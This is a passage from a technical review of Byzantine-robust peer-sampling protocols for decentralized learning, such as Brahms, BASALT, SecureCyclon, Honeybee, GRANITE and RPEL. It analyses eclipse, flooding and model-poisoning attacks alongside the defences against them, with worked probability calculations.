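A node that trains a model must therefore choose its neighbours from either the view or the sample list. If the view's 20 slots are roughly independent, it has a Byzantine majority in almost half of all rounds at f = 0.2, while a sample list of 20 has one with a probability of only about 0.06%. But the sample list is designed to stop changing, so drawing neighbours from it fixes the graph and slows mixing. At f = 0.3, three or four of 210 honest nodes would also get a Byzantine majority by chance and keep it for as long as those neighbours stayed online.

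### Holding out against a targeted attack

Spreading Byzantine pushes evenly raises the average x the most, but an attacker that wants to eclipse one node will concentrate its pushes on that node. A node that has just joined is the most vulnerable target, because its sample list is empty and it appears in no other node's view.

Bortnikov and colleagues treat the attack as a race in which the attacker tries to remove the victim's last honest link before the victim gets one honest node permanently into its sample list. They give the attacker an unrealistic advantage by letting it know exactly how many honest pushes the victim has received, so it can add just enough of its own to stay below the limit. In a network of 1,000 nodes with f = 0.2, a victim with a view of 20 and no help from its sample list was isolated after about ten rounds on average.

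With 40 slots in both lists, nearly all victims had a permanent honest sample within a few rounds, well before the attack could isolate them. With 20 slots, only about half ever got one, because the attack cut off the supply of honest addresses first. These runs did not feed the sample list back into the view. When the victim took a tenth of its view from the sample list, as the full protocol prescribes, it stayed connected even with 20 slots. Lengthening the sample list uses only more memory, whereas lengthening the view increases traffic.

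The limit on pushes also lets an attacker freeze a node's view, including the part that the sample list would otherwise refresh, by sending the node ten pushes per round. With 1,000 nodes and f = 0.2, the adversary can send 1,800 pushes per round, enough to freeze 180 of the 800 honest nodes. Bortnikov and colleagues accept this because the attacker cannot freeze everyone, and because freezing a view does not remove the honest addresses in it. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent isolation, but in gossip learning an attacker could wait until a view has a Byzantine majority and then freeze it.

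The assumption that nodes eventually stop joining and leaving also matters, because Byzantine nodes that stay online and answer every ping never lose a slot, while honest nodes that leave are replaced by new random draws. If f stays at 20% and all the honest nodes in a sample list leave and are replaced once a day, the Byzantine share of the list rises to 36% after one day and about 74% after five. Giving slots new random functions from time to time, even if their occupants are still online, counters this.

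### BASALT

*BASALT* (2021) introduced a protocol that does this, and that uses ranked slots for the whole view instead of a separate list. It works as follows:

1. Each slot in a node's view has its own random function and keeps the best-ranked address the node has received.
2. The node regularly exchanges views with peers and offers every address it receives to every slot.
3. Each slot has a hit counter, which goes up when its current address arrives again. The node prefers to contact the peers with the fewest hits. Flooding raises the attackers' counts, so the node contacts them less often.
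4. At longer intervals, the node passes the addresses in a few slots to the application as random samples. It then gives these slots new random functions and refills them from the addresses in its view.

*Basalt* (2023), the later conference version, calls this a "stubborn chaotic search". It is stubborn because the node keeps searching for the same best-ranked address for each slot until it resets that slot.

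The ranking makes it possible to calculate how well a node is protected. In the earlier network of 300 nodes, with 90 Byzantine nodes and views of 20, the worst case is that the victim has received the addresses of all 90 attackers but of only c honest nodes. Each slot then holds a Byzantine node with probability 90/(90 + c). Since the slots have independent functions, the probability that all 20 hold Byzantine nodes is (90/(90 + c))^20.

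| Honest addresses received (c) | Chance that one slot is Byzantine | Chance that all 20 are |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 34% |
| 20 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 64% | 0.015% |
| 209 (all the others) | 30% | 4 in 100 billion |

Attackers gain nothing by repeating their addresses. The risk of being eclipsed depends on how many different honest addresses a node receives, so the bootstrap set is still important. A node that starts with 5 honest addresses among 90 Byzantine ones has a one in three chance of being eclipsed immediately, but the risk almost disappears once it has received 50 honest addresses.

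The victim also benefits from other nodes' slots. If each of the 209 other honest nodes has 20 slots, each filled by a uniform draw from the other 299 nodes, about 14 of these slots hold the victim's address. Flooding cannot remove the address from those slots, so the honest nodes that own them keep contacting the victim and bringing it new addresses. In Brahms, by contrast, a victim whose view is entirely Byzantine pushes its address only to Byzantine nodes and gradually disappears from honest views.

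A newly reset slot chooses only among the addresses in the node's current view, which may be fewer than 20 if some appear twice, and it needs time to receive the rest. If nodes reset slots quickly, many slots are at this early stage and the Byzantine share rises above f, but if they reset them slowly, the neighbours hardly change. Gossip learning with new neighbours every round would require quick resets, and therefore a higher Byzantine share.

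The BASALT papers compare the protocol with Brahms and an older protocol, Secure Peer Sampling. In simulations, BASALT kept the share of Byzantine nodes in views close to the best possible value and did much better than both.

### Ranking by address range

The 2021 version of BASALT also defends against attackers with many identities by using how internet addresses are allocated. Organisations usually obtain addresses in blocks that share their first digits, or prefix. Renting a hundred addresses in one block is cheap, but obtaining a hundred in different blocks is much harder. BASALT can therefore rank prefixes first, then rank individual addresses only within the best-ranked prefix.

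Suppose the 90 Byzantine nodes have addresses in two blocks, while the 210 honest nodes are spread over 198 others. Ranking individual addresses fills 30% of the slots with Byzantine nodes, whereas ranking blocks first fills only 1%, because those nodes occupy 2 of the 200 blocks. *BASALT* reports a similar effect in a live cryptocurrency network, where the adversary's nodes made up 1.13% of the samples with the protocol and 17.5% without it.

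Giving each address block an equal share of neighbour slots does not help against a botnet of hijacked home computers, whose addresses are already spread over many blocks. It also under-represents honest nodes that share a block, which matters more for learning than for spreading messages. Ten honest nodes in one university's block together get as many slots as a single node with a block to itself. If their data are unusual, the rest of the network learns less from them than it would if nodes were sampled uniformly.

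### Catching nodes that cheat

Brahms and BASALT make cheating less useful without trying to identify the attackers, whereas an older line of work tries to identify and exclude them. In the protocol from *Secure peer sampling* (Jesi, Montresor and van Steen, 2010), nodes send extra messages to estimate how many views each neighbour appears in. If a neighbour appears in far more views than average, the node adds it to its own blacklist.

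However, popularity is only indirect evidence that a node is malicious, because an honest node may happen to appear in many views. A node therefore cannot prove to others that a neighbour is malicious, and the protocol has to give suspects another chance. As a result, the share of malicious links never falls to zero, as Antonov and Voulgaris point out. According to Bortnikov and colleagues, an earlier protocol from the same line of work, which gathered statistics on over-represented addresses, could handle only about as many malicious nodes as a view has slots.

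SecureCyclon, which Antonov and Voulgaris designed to repair the weakness they had demonstrated in Cyclon, replaces suspicion with proof. In this protocol, an entry in a view is a signed token rather than just an address:

1. Once per cycle, a node may create a token that contains its public key, its network address and the current time.
2. When a token changes hands, its current owner adds the new owner's key and signs the result. The token thus carries a record of everyone who has owned it.
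3. To start an exchange with a node, a peer must hand back a token that this node once issued. Without one, the node refuses.

The third rule prevents an attacker from contacting a chosen victim whenever it likes. The first two make the main ways of cheating leave evidence. If two tokens from the same node have timestamps less than one cycle apart, the node issued them too fast. If one copy of a token has passed from A to B to C and another from A to B to F, B has given away the same token twice. To find this evidence, nodes exchange copies of their whole views and their recently used tokens, and compare these with tokens they have already seen.

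Any node can check the two conflicting signatures, so only one node needs to discover them. That node broadcasts them as proof, and every honest node that receives the proof blacklists the offender and drops all tokens that point to it.

Two attacks, with 2% and 0.5% of nodes malicious, had taken over every link in Cyclon. With the defence, the malicious share of links in both attacks rose briefly and then fell to zero. With 40% malicious nodes, the share rose to between 60% and 90% before the honest nodes removed the attackers. The result depended on how many tokens two nodes swapped per exchange. With views of 20, about 7% of the honest nodes ended up eclipsed at eight tokens per exchange, and about 30% at ten. They could not recover because the proofs no longer reached them. With three tokens per exchange, the defence worked even when half of all nodes were malicious.

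Attackers can also accept tokens and give none back. Antonov and Voulgaris counter this by making nodes swap one token at a time and stop as soon as the partner does. A node that has lost a token may keep a copy, which it can use to contact the issuer but cannot pass on. When half the nodes were malicious, this attack turned nearly all links into such copies if nodes swapped everything at once, but about 27% if they swapped one token at a time.

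Attackers can also copy old tokens, which nodes are about to use up and rarely compare with others. When half the nodes were malicious and each node shared the last ten tokens it had used, honest nodes detected only about 5% of these copies. But an attacker has to escape detection every time, and if detections are independent, an attacker that makes 50 copies has a 92% chance of being caught at least once.

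The traffic is modest: Antonov and Voulgaris estimate about 10.5 kilobytes in each direction per exchange, while a model with a million 32-bit parameters takes 4 megabytes. The delay before the attackers are gone could do more harm. For a few cycles in the 40% test, a large majority of the typical honest node's links were malicious. A surrounded node can take on most of the attacker's model within a few rounds. If nodes exchange models once per cycle, much of the damage would therefore be done before the blacklist took effect, although honest neighbours would pull the models back afterwards.

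Blacklisting works only if a banned attacker cannot easily return under a new identity, so SecureCyclon relies on the assumption that identities are hard to obtain. It is designed mainly to stop hub attacks, and Antonov and Voulgaris state that individual nodes may still be eclipsed despite this protection.

### Random walks that others can check

A node can also find new neighbours by a random walk, but as in the early overlay networks, a malicious node on the path can send the walk to another malicious node. *Honeybee* (Zhang and Bojja Venkatakrishnan, 2024) prevents this by not letting the nodes on the path choose the route.

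In each round, all nodes can read the same new public random number, for example from the latest block of a blockchain. A node combines this number with its private key in a verifiable random function, whose output looks random but comes with a proof that the node computed it correctly. The output, rather than the walker or the nodes it visits, determines whether the node may take a walk in this round, how long the walk is, and which entry to follow in each address table, for example the seventh in the first table and the second in the next.

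A malicious node could still change its address table to suit the walk, so Honeybee nodes hold signed copies of their neighbours' tables. When a walker arrives at a node, it already has a copy of that node's table from the previous stop and can compare it with the table the node presents. Whenever two nodes meet, they also compare their copies of the tables of any neighbours they share. If the copies differ by more than normal updates can explain, the nodes publish the two signed versions as proof of fraud.

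The simulated network had 16,384 nodes, each with a table of 24 addresses, and all the malicious nodes tried to eclipse one honest node. The table shows the malicious share of the victim's address table, averaged over 1,000 epochs and five victims. An epoch is the time between one of a node's walks and the next. GossipSub and Kademlia are protocols that blockchains and file-sharing systems use to find peers.

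| Malicious nodes in the network | Honeybee | GossipSub | Kademlia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| 30% | 32.3% | 55.5% | 87.2% |
| 50% | 51.1% | 81.8% | 95.2% |
| 70% | 71.7% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 94.6% | 99.5% | 98.6% |

When malicious nodes made up as much as 70% of the network, their share of the victim's table stayed within three percentage points of their share of the network. When half the nodes were malicious and attacked all the honest nodes at once, they eclipsed more than three quarters of them under GossipSub and Kademlia, and none under Honeybee. If a victim's first table was up to 87.5% malicious, that share returned to near the true 50% within 50 epochs. Both kinds of check were necessary, because when Zhang and Bojja Venkatakrishnan removed either one, 30% malicious nodes were enough to eclipse the victim.

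These figures leave out a simple attack in which malicious nodes do not answer. Zhang and Bojja Venkatakrishnan regard it as less harmful than misdirection because the walker can abandon the walk and try again later. But malicious nodes could answer only when the next stop is also malicious. A walk could then end at an honest node only if every stop on the way was honest. If walks take 14 steps and each step leads to a malicious node with probability f, about 43% of the completed walks end at a malicious node for f = 0.3, and 93% for f = 0.5. Most walks would fail, so the victim's table would deteriorate slowly, but the tolerance of at least 50% probably depends on malicious nodes answering.

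Honeybee also needs more infrastructure than Brahms or BASALT. It relies on a source of public randomness and a trusted server that certifies each node's key and supplies its first random addresses. No nodes joined or left during the simulations. The protocol is also slow. If a tenth of the nodes may take a walk in each round and a round lasts 12 seconds, as on Ethereum, renewing every table takes 24 minutes. That might suit training in which nodes exchange models every few minutes, but not a method that needs a new set of neighbours for every gradient step.

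### Trusted hardware and pooled counts

Some protocols try to correct the bias in what nodes receive by relying on a few trustworthy sources. PuppetCast, an early example, uses a central authority. According to Antonov and Voulgaris, each node gets a fixed list of peers signed by the authority, and nodes exchange only these signed lists, so a malicious node cannot present a false view. However, this requires a central party, which decentralized learning is meant to avoid.

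*RAPTEE* (Pigaglio, Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues, 2022) replaces the authority with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can prove to others which program they are running. Even the machine's owner cannot make it report a false view without the change showing up in the proof. Only some of the nodes need this hardware. According to Antonov and Voulgaris, the protocol lets these nodes circulate more addresses than the others, and it greatly reduces the over-representation of malicious nodes that remains in Brahms. Some over-representation persists, and the protocol requires special hardware and trust in its manufacturer.

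*AUPE* relies on nodes pooling their counts of how often they receive each address. Flooding makes the attackers' addresses arrive more often than the rest. If a node knew that one address was arriving 100 times as often as another, it could accept the more frequent address with one hundredth of the probability each time, so that both had the same chance of entering the view. A single node receives too few messages to estimate these frequencies well, but many nodes together can do better. However, Byzantine nodes can contribute counts too, and could exaggerate how often an honest address appears to make other nodes reject it, so the pool also needs protection.

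A ranked slot is harder to manipulate because it needs no counts. However, its sample is fair only after the slot has had time to settle, whereas correcting for frequency can keep a view changing quickly.

### Hubs chosen from a shared seed

All the protocols so far try to spread links evenly, but Elevator deliberately concentrates them. Its nodes settle on a small number of hubs that every node connects to, which makes paths through the network short. However, an attacker with 2% of the nodes can capture every hub position if those nodes coordinate.

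LIFT, a protocol meant to fix this, chooses the hubs again with a pseudo-random generator. All nodes start the generator from the same seed, so they arrive at the same hubs without voting. LIFT is reported to withstand up to 10% Byzantine nodes.

This figure is open to doubt. The abstract refers to a cryptographically secure generator, but the text uses Java's default one, which has only 48 bits of internal state. Anyone who sees a few of its outputs can work out the rest. A better generator would be easy to substitute, but it would not solve the larger problem that the seed comes from the hubs, some of which the attacker may control.

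An attacker that can choose the seed can try many and keep the one that selects the most Byzantine nodes as hubs. Suppose a network with 10% Byzantine nodes selects ten hubs. A random seed gives the attacker six or more of them about once in 6,800 tries, and all ten about once in 10 billion. An ordinary computer can test 6,800 seeds almost instantly and 10 billion within minutes or hours. A cryptographically secure generator does not prevent this, because the attacker can still run it on each seed and see which hubs it selects. The seed would have to come from a source that no participant controls, such as the public randomness in Honeybee.

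Without that, the 10% figure for LIFT applies only to attackers that do not manipulate the seed. This matters particularly in learning, since attackers in central positions did some of the greatest damage on graphs with hubs.

### From fair addresses to fair models

Except for the hub-based designs, these protocols aim to give each node neighbours that are close to a uniform sample of the network, and to prevent any honest node from staying isolated for long. The evidence that they achieve this comes from counting addresses. The evaluations of Brahms, SecureCyclon and Honeybee did not involve training a model. BASALT's own evaluations didn't either, but others have since tested it in training.

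A small bias in the sampled addresses can matter more for learning than it appears to. When 30% of the network was malicious, malicious nodes made up an average of 32.3% of the addresses sampled by victims using Honeybee. If a node draws 20 neighbours independently, this increase raises the chance that most of them are malicious from 1.7% to about 3%. Single rounds can also be worse than the average over many rounds, and their effects persist in learning.

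Counting addresses also leaves out the data held by the nodes behind them. Two protocols can have the same Byzantine share even if one changes a node's neighbours every round and the other rarely changes them. If data differs between nodes, the first protocol would let the node learn from many more datasets. It would also give an attacker more chances, and whether the benefit outweighs this risk depends on the models, the data and the aggregation rule, none of which these simulations include.

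## Neighbour sampling tested in decentralized training

If a node's view is entirely Byzantine in one round out of ten and entirely honest in the other nine, its Byzantine share averages 10%. That average is low enough for spreading messages, but a node that averages its model equally with those of 20 neighbours moves 20/21 of the way to the attackers' model in the Byzantine round.

The damage then spreads to other honest nodes. Suppose all honest models are close to 0 and the attackers send 1,000. The victim ends the bad round at about 952. In the next round, an honest node that has the victim among its 20 neighbours moves to about 45, and nodes that later pull its model also move. Each step dilutes the poison, but the attackers can offset this by sending 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. Belal and colleagues call this a domino effect. Because of it, a sampling protocol for learning has to limit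 the local Byzantine fraction in every round.

### A node that remembers every address

GRANITE, their method, combines a sampling protocol with a rule for how many models to distrust. The sampling protocol uses ranked slots, as BASALT does, but also keeps a history of every address the node has ever received. In each round, a node does the following:

1. It sends its view to one random neighbour and requests the view of another.
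2. It adds all the addresses it receives to its history and never deletes any.
3. It fills each slot of its view with the address in the history that the slot's random function ranks best.
4. It estimates what share of its view may be Byzantine, and from this calculates a filtering threshold b, the number of models to distrust.
5. It pulls its neighbours' models, combines them using a robust rule with that threshold, and takes a gradient step.

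With fixed ranking functions, the neighbours would eventually stop changing. Nodes therefore keep replacing the functions, in the experiments every round.

The history matters most when a slot gets a new function. A BASALT node refills the slot from its current view and the addresses that arrive next. Suppose the view contains 14 honest addresses and 90 attackers send theirs before any other honest address arrives. The node then fills the slot from 104 addresses and selects an attacker 87% of the time. If the node instead has a history with 200 honest addresses, it selects an attacker 90 times out of 290, or 31%.

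A history of addresses takes up little memory compared with a model. At about 40 bytes per entry, 100,000 addresses use 4 megabytes, as much as a model with a million 32-bit parameters.

### How fast the Byzantine share falls

To bound the Byzantine share of a view, Belal and colleagues assume that every history contains all B Byzantine addresses from the start. If C(t) is the number of honest addresses in the history at round t, each slot is Byzantine with probability

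B(t) = B / (B + C(t))

C(t) grows as honest addresses arrive, but more slowly as more of them turn out to be repeats. With H honest nodes and α honest addresses arriving per round, this gives

C(t) = H − (H − C(0)) e^(−αt/H)

Let h = C(0) / (C(0) + B) be the honest share at the start. The rate α has two parts. A pulled view contributes h²v honest addresses on average, because both the peer and the addresses in its reply must be honest. Pushed views contribute H/(n − 1) × hv, where n is the number of nodes.

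In an example network of 300 nodes, 30 are Byzantine, and each node has a view of 20 addresses and a history that starts with 27 honest ones. The honest share of the history is then h = 27/57 = 0.47, and the Byzantine share is B(0) = 30/57 = 0.53. Each round brings about 4.5 honest addresses from pulls and 8.6 from pushes, so α is about 13. By round 20, the number of honest addresses in the history, C, is about 178, and B(20) = 30/208 = 0.14. By round 60, C is about 257 and B(60) = 0.10, which is almost the Byzantine fraction of the whole network.

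The formula keeps α constant, although the share of honest nodes in the views that nodes exchange grows over time. This makes the bound more pessimistic. The push term makes it more optimistic, because it assumes that honest nodes push to random members of the network. In step 1 they push to random members of their views, and at the start more than half of those may be Byzantine. An honest node would then receive only about 0.47 honest pushes in the first round, compared with 0.90 in the formula. If α and the push term both follow the current Byzantine share, C(t) in this example stays below the formula's value for about three rounds, so the bound is slightly too optimistic at first. C(t) then rises above the formula's value and the bound becomes too pessimistic, with a Byzantine share at round 20 of 11% instead of 14%.

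The measured Byzantine shares of views were well below the bound. Under unlimited flooding, the bound started at 62%, while the measured share was 32% and fell close to the global fraction within about 20 rounds.

The protocol needs only one honest address in the bootstrap set to avoid permanent isolation, but if every node started with just one, the formula's value would take nearly 480 rounds to reach 0.14. The experiments lasted 100 rounds and started each node with 30 or 60 random addresses.

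### How many models to discard

B(t) is an expected share, and a view can contain more Byzantine nodes by chance. GRANITE allows for this with a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often a sum of independent yes-or-no outcomes exceeds its expected value by a given factor. If X is the number of Byzantine nodes in a view, then for any δ > 0

P(X ≥ (1 + δ) v B(t)) ≤ exp(−δ² v B(t) / (2 + δ))

The node chooses an acceptable failure probability ε, finds the δ that makes the right-hand side equal to ε, and sets its threshold to

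b(t) = (1 + δ) v B(t)

For v = 20, B(t) = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of Byzantine neighbours is 2, δ is 4.87, and the threshold is 5.87 × 2 = 11.7, which rounds to 12. Geometric Trimmed Sum would discard the 12 most distant of the 20 models.

A threshold of 12 is higher than the target requires. Under the same assumption of independent slots, the exact probability that more than seven of the 20 neighbours are Byzantine is 0.04%, so discarding seven would be enough. With a threshold of 12, a node discards at least ten honest models in a typical round. If the nodes' data differ, these will tend to be the models it could learn the most from.

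The threshold cannot exceed v − 1, so a node always keeps at least one model. The next table shows how this limit affects networks with 10% and 30% Byzantine nodes. Both have 300 nodes and bootstrap sets of 30 addresses, and ε is 0.001.

| Round | B(t), 10% Byzantine | Models discarded | B(t), 30% Byzantine | Models discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 19 of 20 | 0.81 | 19 of 20 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 14 | 0.55 | 19 |
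| 60 | 0.10 | 12 | 0.39 | 19 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 12 | 0.30 | 19 |

With 30% Byzantine nodes, the formula gives 19.2 even after the history is complete, so the threshold never adapts and the node learns from one neighbour per round. Belal and colleagues do not state which ε they used in their experiments. With ε = 0.1, the threshold would eventually fall to between 12 and 13.

Keeping only the nearest model also exposes a node to the echo attack, in which a Byzantine neighbour returns the victim's own model. The returned model is at distance zero, so the victim keeps it and discards the others. When 30% of nodes are Byzantine, a view of 20 contains at least one Byzantine node 99.9% of the time. The victim would then learn from almost no one, even though most of its neighbours were honest. The experiments did not include this attack.

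### The flooding experiment

Belal and colleagues trained models on 300 nodes, each with a view of 20 peers, and made 10% or 30% of the nodes Byzantine. They trained a convolutional network, a design suited to images, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and a simpler network on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. They divided the data with a Dirichlet parameter of 5, which makes the split only moderately uneven.

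The Byzantine nodes attacked both the models and the views. They used two poisoning attacks, each of which adds a scaled disturbance to the victim's own model and searches for the scale that does the most harm:

- Fall of Empires pushes the victim in the direction opposite to the average honest model.
- A Little Is Enough measures how much honest models vary in each parameter and shifts the victim by a multiple of that amount, which keeps the poison small and hard to detect.

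An honest node sent its view to one neighbour per round. A Byzantine node sent 20 Byzantine addresses to F honest nodes, where F was 1, 2 or unlimited. When F was unlimited, it sent them to every honest node in its view. It also answered every request for its view with 20 Byzantine addresses. The training comparison with BASALT used F = 2, which is mild flooding.

For that comparison, nodes pulled models from the views BASALT produced and combined them using Clipped Sum with a fixed threshold. In one setting, nodes treated all models but one as untrusted. In the other two, the threshold was four and six times the number of Byzantine neighbours expected without flooding. The results are F1-scores, which measure classification quality by combining the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

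With 10% Byzantine nodes, the two looser BASALT settings failed on MNIST under Fall of Empires and fluctuated heavily on Purchase100. Their thresholds were 8 and 12, so views of 20 nodes must at times have contained more than 12 Byzantine ones, although only 2 would be expected without flooding. The Purchase100 model recovered between these episodes, but the MNIST model never did, probably because its parameters had grown too large for normal training. The strictest BASALT setting reached 91%, and GRANITE reached 93%. Under A Little Is Enough, all the methods came close to the best possible score.

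With 30% Byzantine nodes, training failed even under the strictest BASALT setting. Under the Fall of Empires attack, scores began to fall at round 18 on MNIST and round 4 on Purchase100, and training diverged completely within 30 and 16 rounds respectively. Under A Little Is Enough, the models learned almost nothing for the first 40 to 60 rounds because each node used only one model per round. The MNIST score later dropped from 67% to 0.1% within 16 rounds. Training also failed under the looser settings, but these results are hard to interpret. The settings were four and six times the expected number of Byzantine models, which comes to 24 and 36 when a view holds only 20 models, and the paper does not explain how nodes applied them.

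The collapse coincided with the honest subgraph breaking up. Belal and colleagues measured the share of honest nodes in the subgraph's largest strongly connected component, where every node can reach every other along directed links. With 10% Byzantine nodes, both protocols kept the honest nodes connected. With 30%, about 60% of the honest nodes were outside the largest component under BASALT after 40 rounds, while GRANITE's graph stayed connected.

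GRANITE's training came close to the best possible score in most settings. The exception was Purchase100 with 30% Byzantine nodes under the Fall of Empires attack, where performance stayed high with Geometric Trimmed Sum but not with Clipped Sum. Belal and colleagues suggest that Clipped Sum needs more neighbours. The ordinary trimmed mean was inadequate against these attacks even with GRANITE's sampling, so the choice of aggregation rule still mattered.

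### Which part of GRANITE does the work

Belal and colleagues tested the adaptive threshold by replacing it with fixed values on MNIST with 10% Byzantine nodes. A threshold of 4, twice the expected number of Byzantine neighbours, failed. With a threshold of 8, training started slowly but ended at about the same score as with the adaptive threshold. With a threshold of 12, the learning curve was indistinguishable from the adaptive one.

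The last result suggests that GRANITE's advantage comes from the history. In one of its settings with 10% Byzantine nodes, BASALT also had a threshold of 12, and it failed on the same dataset under the Fall of Empires attack. The paper does not specify which attack was used in the test of fixed thresholds, but if it was also Fall of Empires, the two runs differed mainly in how nodes chose their neighbours.

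An adaptive threshold could still be useful, because an operator may not know in advance that 12 is a good value and 4 a poor one. Belal and colleagues also expect that keeping more models late in training would help when tasks are harder or nodes have less data, but they did not test this. With ε = 0.001, the formula settles at 12, so a large benefit would be surprising in this network.

### The savings over theory

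Belal and colleagues report that GRANITE works on graphs up to nine times sparser than required by the theory in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, which covers fixed graphs. Without a limit on the local Byzantine fraction, a node has to assume that all the Byzantine nodes could be its neighbours. In a network of 300, Geometric Trimmed Sum then has to discard 30 models when 10% of nodes are Byzantine and 90 when 30% are. Clipped Sum has to clip twice as many. A node needs more neighbours than the number of models it discards or clips, so the comparison takes one more than each number as the minimum and divides it by GRANITE's 20 neighbours.

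| Rule | Byzantine nodes | Minimum neighbours in theory | Ratio to GRANITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Trimmed Sum | 10% | 31 | 1.6 |
| Geometric Trimmed Sum | 30% | 91 | 4.6 |
| Clipped Sum | 10% | 61 | 3.1 |
| Clipped Sum | 30% | 181 | 9 |

These ratios compare a worst-case requirement with an experimental result. The theory covers every attack and every placement of the Byzantine nodes, whereas GRANITE withstood two particular attacks. BASALT with 20 neighbours also succeeded in some of the same tests, where its ratios would be the same. Belal and colleagues leave a convergence proof for GRANITE to future work. The ninefold figure comes from Clipped Sum with 30% Byzantine nodes, the combination that performed poorly on Purchase100 under one of the two attacks.

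### Where GRANITE's assumptions could fail

GRANITE requires B, the number of Byzantine nodes, or an upper limit on it. A moderate underestimate may do little harm because the threshold is set cautiously. If nodes assume 30 Byzantine nodes when there are 90, each eventually discards 12 models per round, and a random view of 20 contains more than 12 Byzantine nodes only about 0.13% of the time. That still amounts to about 27 failures among 210 honest nodes over 100 rounds. An overestimate is safer but makes nodes discard most of the models they could learn from.

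The threat model also excludes Sybil attacks, which ranked slots do not protect against. If an attacker increased its identities from 30 to 270, it would hold half the entries even in a complete history.

Turnover is a problem because nodes never delete an address. Belal and colleagues expect little turnover, since a participant has to stay until late in training to get a good model. But suppose half of the 270 honest nodes leave and the 30 Byzantine ones stay. A view of 20 then contains about 11 addresses of nodes that still respond, two of them Byzantine. The formula still includes the departed nodes, so the threshold stays at about 12 and a node would discard every model it received. Nodes could use regular pings, as in Brahms, to find and remove dead addresses, but they would also have to update their estimates of how many honest nodes remain.

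Another assumption is that training can recover from any attack in the first rounds, before the history has filled up. This is plausible if the attack only tries to lower accuracy and does not drive the parameters to extreme values. It is less plausible if the attacker wants to reconstruct a victim's training images, because that may require control of the victim's model for only a round or two. A node that joins late is also vulnerable in its own first rounds, even if the rest of the network is already stable.

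Finally, the handwritten-digit and shopping-record tasks were small and easy enough that a node could discard more than half of its neighbours' models and still learn well. This may not hold for harder tasks or more uneven data.

### RPEL and the worst draw of a whole training run

Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL), by El Mrini and colleagues, assumes that random sampling already works. In each round, every node draws s random peers from the whole network and pulls their models. Because each round is a fresh draw, attackers cannot choose which nodes pull their models, and they gain nothing by taking over different machines from one round to the next.

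After a local training step, a node combines its own model with the s models it has pulled, in two stages. It first replaces each model with the average of that model and those nearest to it, which brings honest models closer together. It then applies the trimmed mean. Both stages require a value for b, the largest number of Byzantine models the node has to withstand.

El Mrini and colleagues set b to the highest number of malicious neighbours that any honest node is likely to draw in any training round. They call b/(s + 1) the effective adversarial fraction, where s is the number of neighbours a node samples and the 1 counts its own model. This fraction must stay below ½ so that honest models outnumber malicious ones even in the worst likely draw.

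In one of their experiments, 10 of 100 nodes were Byzantine, and each node pulled 15 models per round for 200 rounds. On average, a draw contained 1.5 Byzantine nodes. But 90 honest nodes made 200 draws each, 18,000 in total, and the hypergeometric distribution predicts the following:

| Byzantine nodes in a draw of 15 | Probability per draw | Expected number among 18,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 4.2% | 760 |
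| 5 or more | 0.66% | 119 |
| 6 or more | 0.066% | 12 |
| 7 or more | 0.0041% | 0.7 |
| 8 or more | 0.00015% | 0.03 |

The chance that at least one draw contains seven Byzantine nodes is about 50%, and the chance that at least one contains eight is about 3%. So b = 7, and the effective adversarial fraction is 7/16 = 0.44, more than four times the global fraction of 0.1. El Mrini and colleagues find b by simulating all the draws several times and taking the highest number of Byzantine nodes in any draw. They repeat this for different values of s and choose the smallest s that keeps the effective fraction below the desired level.

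GRANITE's failure probability, by contrast, applies to one node in one round. With ε = 0.001, it would allow 27 failures among 270 honest nodes over 100 rounds, although the real number is far smaller because the Chernoff bound is loose.

El Mrini and colleagues say that more than 10 Byzantine nodes in this network would push the fraction past ½ and make robust aggregation fail. But with 11, there is only about a 9% chance that any node draws eight Byzantine nodes even once in the whole run. If that happens, the run loses its guarantee, but one tied draw among 17,800 would not necessarily ruin the training.

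The benefit of random sampling grows with the size of the network, because the number of peers each node pulls from, s, needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In the simulations of 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, pulling from 30 peers preserved an honest majority in every draw for 200 rounds. A direct calculation for the 90,000 honest nodes (the paper's text gives 80,000) gives about a 6% chance that at least one draw would lack an honest majority. Pulling from a few more peers would make that chance negligible. A node that had to outnumber all 10,000 Byzantine nodes would need more than 20,000 models per round.

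### RPEL's results and its proof

El Mrini and colleagues tested RPEL against Fall of Empires, A Little Is Enough and sign flipping, in which attackers reverse the direction of an update. On MNIST, accuracy was high with 10 Byzantine nodes out of 100 and with 6 out of 30. In the 30-node test, the effective adversarial fraction was 6/16, or 0.375.

In a CIFAR-10 test of RPEL, three of 20 nodes were Byzantine and each node pulled six models per round for 2,000 rounds. Some node was almost certain to draw all three attackers at some point, so the effective adversarial fraction was 3/7 = 0.43. Accuracy still came close to 75% under each of the three types of attack. It was no higher when each node pulled from all 19 others, so random sampling cut communication by about two thirds without visibly reducing accuracy. The data in this test were spread nearly evenly across nodes, with a Dirichlet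 parameter of 10. RPEL also performed well in further runs with parameters of 1 and 0.5.

El Mrini and colleagues compared RPEL with CS₊, Geometric Trimmed Sum and a practical version of ClippedGossip on fixed random graphs with the same communication budget. RPEL was more robust, especially when each node had few neighbours. Its worst honest node was also consistently more accurate, because no node in RPEL keeps the same Byzantine neighbours for the whole run. The Byzantine nodes in the fixed graphs had random positions. A more harmful placement would only have increased RPEL's lead, because RPEL has no fixed positions to exploit.

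Unlike GRANITE, RPEL has a convergence proof. After T rounds, the average squared gradient, which would be zero at an optimum, is at most on the order of

√( (b + 1)σ² / ((s + 1)T) ) + (b + 1)G² / (s + 1)

Here σ² measures the noise in the gradients and G² measures how much the honest nodes' data differ. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. With uneven data, the attackers can therefore keep the model away from the optimum indefinitely, at a distance proportional to the effective adversarial fraction.

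The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments. It requires an aggregation rule whose squared error is less than a sixth of the variance among the honest models, whichever of the received models are honest. No rule can meet this requirement when a node has 16 models and up to seven may be Byzantine. Suppose each model is a single number, and nine are 0 and seven are 1. If the seven ones are Byzantine, all the honest models are 0, so the rule has to return 0. But if seven of the zeros are Byzantine instead, the honest average is 7/9, and returning 0 gives a squared error 3.5 times the honest variance.

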